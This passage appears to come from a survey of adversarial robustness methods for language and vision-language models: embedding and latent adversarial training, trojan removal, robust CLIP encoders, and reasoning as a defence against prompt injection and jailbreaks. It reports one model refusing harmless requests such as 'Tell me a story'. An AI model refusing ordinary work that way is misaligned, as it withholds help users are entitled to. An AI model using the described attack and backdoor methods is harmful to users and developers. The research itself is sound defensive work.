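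The researchers set ε at roughly 5–30% of the average length of an embedding. Unrelated vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so two embeddings of length 1 would typically be about 1.4 apart. The allowed region around a word probably contains no other word, and text attacks lie outside it, so geometry doesn't guarantee that robustness carries over to text attacks. But the attacks in training do matter, because robustness hardly changed when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma in the same way without them.

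The main advantage of CAT and CAPO over training on real text is that they need less computation. R2D2, an earlier method that searches for harmful wording during training, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes for each attack, compared with 20 for CAT. Over all of training, R2D2 used about 700 times as many passes as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO.

R2D2 also answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also phrased as commands. Such refusals usually don't show up in MMLU results because testers leave out the chat formatting. When Xhonneux and colleagues included it, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions. CAT caused 20 refusals in Mistral and 217 in another model, Zephyr, so it reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

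### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the network. If f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g is the rest, the objective is:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this to prepare models for failures that developers have not found. Deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, so a small shift there might trigger a harmful behaviour even if nobody knows which input would. However, some shifted activations correspond to no possible input, so training may guard against failures that could never happen.

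Latent adversarial training (LAT) has been tested on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants by altering training data and that a trigger sets off. In an image classifier, LAT usually gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than ordinary adversarial training, both for trojans and for 18 attacks left out of training. The advantage was much smaller for a text classifier. In the chatbot Llama-2 7B, LAT removed trojans better than adversarial training on one of two datasets and worse on the other. Some settings of both methods strengthened the trojans.

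In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed the perturbation at a specific harmful reply, as Xhonneux and colleagues had. They ran PGD on the activations at four layers, with a separate L2 budget for each, and changed only the positions that held the user's request. On Llama-3 8B, the average success rate of six attacks was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training, and 1.8% after training that perturbed both embeddings and activations. The combined training lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. Because the best model used both kinds of perturbation, this comparison doesn't show how much perturbing activations contributed by itself.

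LAT had a clearer effect on trojans. The researchers took five models with planted triggers and trained them to prefer harmless replies, without knowing the triggers. For one model, the average safety score of triggered replies, as rated by a separate model, was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 with LAT. LAT also made it harder to restore knowledge that the researchers had trained a model to forget. Retraining on two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it.

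All of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on the data, layers and perturbation size. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that LAT needs more than 150,000 training examples and can make models much less useful. The paper's own method trains on abstract character traits instead of specific harms, and it reports similar robustness with a thousandth of the data. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement about its personality, and the model is trained to disagree.

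*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by learning a small correction to the activations instead of retraining every weight. The correction worked best when it was applied to several tokens at the end of the text, but not in the last layers.

### Robust image encoders

Pixels can change by small amounts, so PGD works on a vision-language model's images without any of these adaptations. Many such models use the image encoder from CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors and gives matching pairs similar vectors. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". Learning from captions did not make CLIP robust. Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP's perceptual manifolds are almost as high-dimensional as the space of images, even for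 a caption of random letters.

Most defences fine-tune the image encoder on attacked images. TeCoA, which *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) identifies as the first, trains it to match each attacked image to the caption for its class. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), this can overfit to the training classes. An alternative, FARE, needs no captions. It makes the new encoder F_θ give an attacked image nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean one, by minimising:

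max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖F_θ(x + δ) − F_original(x)‖₂²

Like VAT, FARE uses a model's own output as the target, but FARE takes that output from a frozen copy of the original network. Keeping the vectors similar also lets a developer put the new encoder into an existing chatbot. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) does this with LLaVA, an open vision-language model, to avoid separate adversarial training for each task.

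*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of LLaVA on attacked images. The first two columns give caption-quality scores, and the others give accuracy on questions about images.

| Model | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with FARE encoder | 31.0 | 17.5 | 23.0% | 9.1% |
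| Delta2-LLaVA | 95.4 | 57.0 | 61.0% | 32.4% |

Delta2-LLaVA was trained adversarially from the start, first while CLIP learned from web images and captions and then while the chatbot learned to follow instructions. This takes much more compute than fine-tuning an encoder. Its training also used ε = 8/255, compared with 2/255 for the FARE encoder, so the table can't separate the effect of the larger ε from that of the extra training.

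Recent methods aim to improve fine-tuning. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses data and an objective closer to those of CLIP's original training, and reports that robustness transfers better to new datasets and that less clean accuracy is lost. The semantic-aware method uses richer descriptions of each image to create attacks that don't depend on one exact caption.

CLIP's text encoder needs protection too. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes the first adversarial fine-tuning of this encoder, which made it more accurate at classifying attacked text. The paper did not test attacks that alter the image and text together. It also left out attacks that replace whole words, because these often change the text's meaning.

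### Are these problems harder than image classification?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that attacks and defences for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the label while keeping the perturbation within a set limit. "Harmful" text, by contrast, has no formal definition, and an attacker may write anything. If the weights are public, the attacker may also retrain the model, which would make attacking an image classifier trivial.

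Without a bounded set of inputs, neither a proof nor a search can cover every attack. Rando and colleagues describe latent adversarial training (LAT) as a form of "virtual" adversarial training. They class it among the ad hoc defences because robustness to small changes in a model's internal activations doesn't imply any measurable robustness to adversarial text. They also report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. That gap may have narrowed now that AI agents can invent attacks, as in *Claudini*.

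Testing is harder because researchers usually rely on another language model to decide whether a reply is harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the replies their automated judge marked as successful attacks might have been false positives. A defence can also look effective because it filters out the replies the judge would flag. Developers often update commercial models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

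Some researchers reply that the field is finally working on real threats instead of toy problems. Others think preventing harmful replies could be simpler than classifying images, because a model should never give certain instructions, whereas an image classifier must still output "cat" for a picture of a cat. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can be expressed in so many ways that such a ban is hard to define or test. They recommend studying narrower problems with exact rules like the norm ball used for images.

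Salvatore and colleagues also see adversarial images as a warm-up for AI alignment, because both require correct behaviour over an enormous range of inputs. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a solution for images would work for text. The evidence for specific methods is stronger, since PGD on embeddings and activations has improved robustness to real text attacks.

### Can extra reasoning replace adversarial training?

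Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning alone makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

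Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between differed little. Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning usually improves ordinary performance as well.

More reasoning gave little protection when the attacker could reword requests for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this mainly to ambiguity in their policies, which might allow an answer to the reworded request. More reasoning did help against attacks that optimised embeddings by gradient descent, but an attacker with enough unrestricted embedding vectors almost always succeeded. Researchers have found ways around the safeguards of all leading models, and Zaremba and colleagues did not claim that reasoning had made theirs unbreakable.

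Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, reproduced the main result on 12 open models. One model, QwQ-32B, correctly ignored about 35% of planted instructions when limited to 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% when limited to 16,000. As in the original study, the higher limit barely changed refusals of harmful requests.

They also found that the effect reverses if an attacker can read the reasoning and it counts as part of the output. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that this happens within L tokens is at least:

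1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In tests with planted instructions, the share of one model's reasoning that stayed free of unwanted content fell from about 90% to below 20%. How much this matters depends on the attack. A password that appears in the reasoning has leaked, but a model can mention a planted instruction without following it.

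Extra reasoning helped less against attacked images. In Zaremba and colleagues' tests, it lowered the success rate of images designed to fool another chatbot only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues proposed that reasoning helps only if the model already represents the attacked image well enough to follow instructions about it. They ran PGD with ε = 16/255 to make the three LLaVA models produce an insult, with and without an instruction to ignore text in the image. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, and a higher loss means the attack is further from success.

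| Model | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| LLaVA with FARE encoder | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. Each figure averages just two runs, but a test with a full reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 (about 20 billion parameters), had a similar result. Longer reasoning helped it little on attacked images until the researchers fine-tuned its image encoder with FARE's method. Adversarial training and extra reasoning therefore seem to work better together, at least for images.
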